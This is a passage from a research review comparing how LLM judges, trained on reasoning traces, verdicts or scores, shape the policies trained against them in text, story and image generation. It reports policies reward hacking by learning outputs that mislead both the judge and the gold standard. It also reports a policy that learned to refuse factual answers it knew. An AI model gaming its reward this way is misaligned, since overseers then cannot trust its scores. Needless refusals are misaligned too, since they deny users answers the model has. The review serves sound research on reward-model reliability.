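A judge's agreement with the gold standard doesn't predict how well the policies trained against it will do. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the 8B judge taught by traces, yet only the second led to policies that the gold standard scored highly. The 4B judge taught by traces and the 8B judge with verdict-only training had even closer levels of agreement, at 85.94 and 85.99, but the gold standard also scored their policies very differently. All of these judges gave high scores to the policies trained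 against them, so those scores didn't show which policies the gold standard would score poorly.

Other remedies didn't prevent reward hacking with the score-only judges. Larger judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak first. A penalty for moving away from the original model made no useful difference at any of the four strengths. Rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained 14B judge from 41.73 to 60.90, but added less than two points once the judge had trained on scores, perhaps because it had already learned most of what was in the rubrics.

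Writing before scoring doesn't by itself explain why the trace-taught judges succeeded, because the judges trained only on verdicts did that too. The length of the reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues had the gold-standard judge reason more briefly and trained additional 8B judges on the shorter traces.

| Average reasoning | Agreement | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 982 tokens | 89.34 | High scores |
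| 200 tokens | 85.99 | Stronger than with 43 tokens, but below 982 on average |
| 43 tokens | 79.88 | The most severe reward hacking of the three |

The judge with the shortest reasoning may have been weaker partly because it had less training data, about 125,000 examples. The researchers kept only cases where brief and long reasoning led to the same decision. Judge size also mattered, since policies trained against a 1.7B judge taught with traces still declined, though less than those trained against a 1.7B judge taught only with scores.

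### Whose mistakes the policy exploits

On reading the outputs, Liu and colleagues found that the high-scoring policies had learned outputs that misled the gold-standard judge too.

A judge trained on scores alone makes mistakes that the gold standard doesn't. When a policy exploits them, the gold standard's score falls, and the researchers can see that something is wrong. A judge that has learned the gold standard's reasoning may also have learned its blind spots. A policy that exploits a shared blind spot scores well with both, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal the problem.

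Suppose the gold standard tends to skip checking the closure date when a bridge summary cites the engineers by name. A judge trained on its reasoning traces is shown thousands of examples of that omission. A policy could then give wrong dates, cite the engineers, and get top scores from both the judge and the gold standard. A judge trained on scores might overlook the date for a different reason, and the gold standard would catch the error.

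This explanation is plausible but unproven. The Llama policy trained against the 4B judge taught by traces also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, about level with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, judged that test. The weakness may therefore be common to many language models, in which case the small judge needn't have inherited it from this particular teacher. Training judges on traces from several teachers with different known weaknesses would help settle the question.

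On either explanation, a high score from the teacher doesn't show that the work is better, and agreement from an unrelated model is less reassuring than one might hope. Other results have the same problem. For example, the joint reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* led to a policy that scored 7% higher in creative writing on the same benchmark, but that figure alone can't show that the writing improved.

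The one clue in the training curves was that the gold standard's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. Real skill in writing and answering questions rarely improves that suddenly, so a jump like this is a good reason to look at the outputs.

### When the gold standard doesn't reason

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar comparison on short stories, and judges that gave no reasons did better. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes to pick the better of two stories without reasoning. Smaller judges then learned from its verdicts. Answer-only judges imitated the verdicts, while thinking judges wrote out their reasoning and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict.

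The thinking judges were more accurate on a fixed test at all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But policies trained against the answer-only judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold standard in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons. The evidence for individual settings is weaker, because only five of the eight gaps had error margins that excluded zero, and those margins don't account for variation between training runs.

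In one run, a 4B policy over-optimised against its thinking judge. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold standard fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. More training could also make a thinking judge more accurate but less useful for training policies. One checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

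Both studies find that reasoning judges trained only on verdicts can score well on a fixed test and still train policies badly. They differ on whether a judge that writes no reasons can do well. One possible explanation is that the best judges in each study worked the same way as its gold standard. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the gold standard reasoned at length, and the judges that had learned its reasoning did best. In the study by Raychev and colleagues, the gold standard answered directly, and so did the most successful judges. Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that their answer-only judges share preferences with the gold standard that have little to do with quality.

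Their follow-up checks give some support to that suspicion. A different Qwen model compared stories from the best-rated policies and preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side began with the same line. The study changed both the training method and the format, so its results don't show whether reasoning itself was the problem.

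### Scores and critiques for image generators

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares judges by using them to train image generators. The paper's own judge, also called RationalRewards, is an eight-billion-parameter model that writes a critique of an image and scores the image on up to four qualities, such as how well it follows the request.

A 32-billion-parameter teacher model wrote the training rationales after it was given a label showing which of two images people had preferred. The researchers then gave the teacher each rationale without the label and kept the 72% that let it identify the preferred image. Like the filters on text rationales, this filter doesn't check whether the claims are true.

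They trained three generators against this judge, the scalar model MultiReward, and the teacher with no training on preferences. The table gives overall scores on UniGenBench++, a test of generating images from text.

| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | Untrained 32B judge | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 60.97 | 60.12 | 66.53 | 70.34 |
| SD-3.5-Medium | 60.71 | 62.55 | 66.71 | 70.56 |
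| Qwen-Image | 78.36 | 75.61 | 80.17 | 82.60 |

Training against the scalar judge made two of the three generators worse. The study also shows images from such a run getting visibly worse while the reward rose. These results agree with Liu and colleagues' finding that judges taught by written reasoning can train higher-scoring policies than judges that output only numbers. They are also somewhat better evidence of real improvement, because the scores came from a public benchmark instead of the teacher.

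But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. The scalar judges had different training data, and the researchers chose reinforcement learning prompts on which RationalRewards had given the generators low scores, which may have favoured their own judge. In image editing, the untrained 32B judge did no better than a scalar judge called EditReward. One generator's score rose from 3.52 to 3.67 with the untrained judge, 3.66 with EditReward and 3.84 with RationalRewards. Writing critiques was evidently not enough there without training on preferences.

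Wang and colleagues argue that their judge resists reward hacking because it has to justify a score before giving it. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because judges that reasoned at length were also misled in the experiments with text. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge inherits its teacher's systematic blind spots.

During reinforcement learning, a program averages the scores for the separate qualities into one number, and the generator never receives the critique. This average can hide a weakness, as a rubric total can. For example, SD-3.5-Medium improved overall while its score for rendering text fell from 15.23 to 10.05.

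The critique reaches the generator only in a separate procedure without training, in which the judge criticises an image and rewrites the request for a second attempt. On a test of physically realistic editing, this procedure raised one generator's score from 41.07 to 48.12, while reinforcement learning raised it to 44.25. Rewriting the request without looking at the image raised it to 45.28, so the critique accounts for only part of the gain.

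### How a judge's doubt becomes a policy's rule

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) measured how much of a judge's blind spot passes to the policy. It used models of seven to eight billion parameters that learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct, without writing reasons, and a threshold turned that estimate into a verdict.

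With a lenient threshold, the policies learned to answer everything, so the researchers tightened it. At the strictest setting, one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the Llama policy refused to name 98% of the 187 such capitals it had known before, although none of these questions had appeared in training. A policy trained with an answer key refused 2%. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the judge-trained policy still got 94% of the refused capitals right.

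To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers.

| Rejected, out of 12 | Unseen former-state capitals that Llama refused |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 12 | 97% |

Four verdicts are about half a percent of the 750 training questions, so they would hardly affect the judge's measured overall accuracy. At the strictest setting, the Llama policy also refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

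The judge's knowledge of individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. Even training against an answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one extra answer per hundred. A judge that systematically doubts one kind of question can therefore do more harm than one that makes the same number of scattered mistakes.

The study used short factual questions and no judges that write rationales, so it can't show whether reasons would have prevented the loss. With a majority vote of five judges, the two policies still lost 85% and 95% of the category, because the judges shared the same doubt. The loss didn't show up in the averages, since policies trained with equally strict but random rejections refused about as many known answers overall (26.6 per hundred questions, against 25.5).

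Before training, Yue and Vance recommend having the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting the rejections for each kind of question. After training, developers can count refusals in the same way, because "I don't know" is easy to recognise. The misleading outputs in the study by Liu and colleagues contained no such recognisable phrase, and people had to read them to discover the problem.
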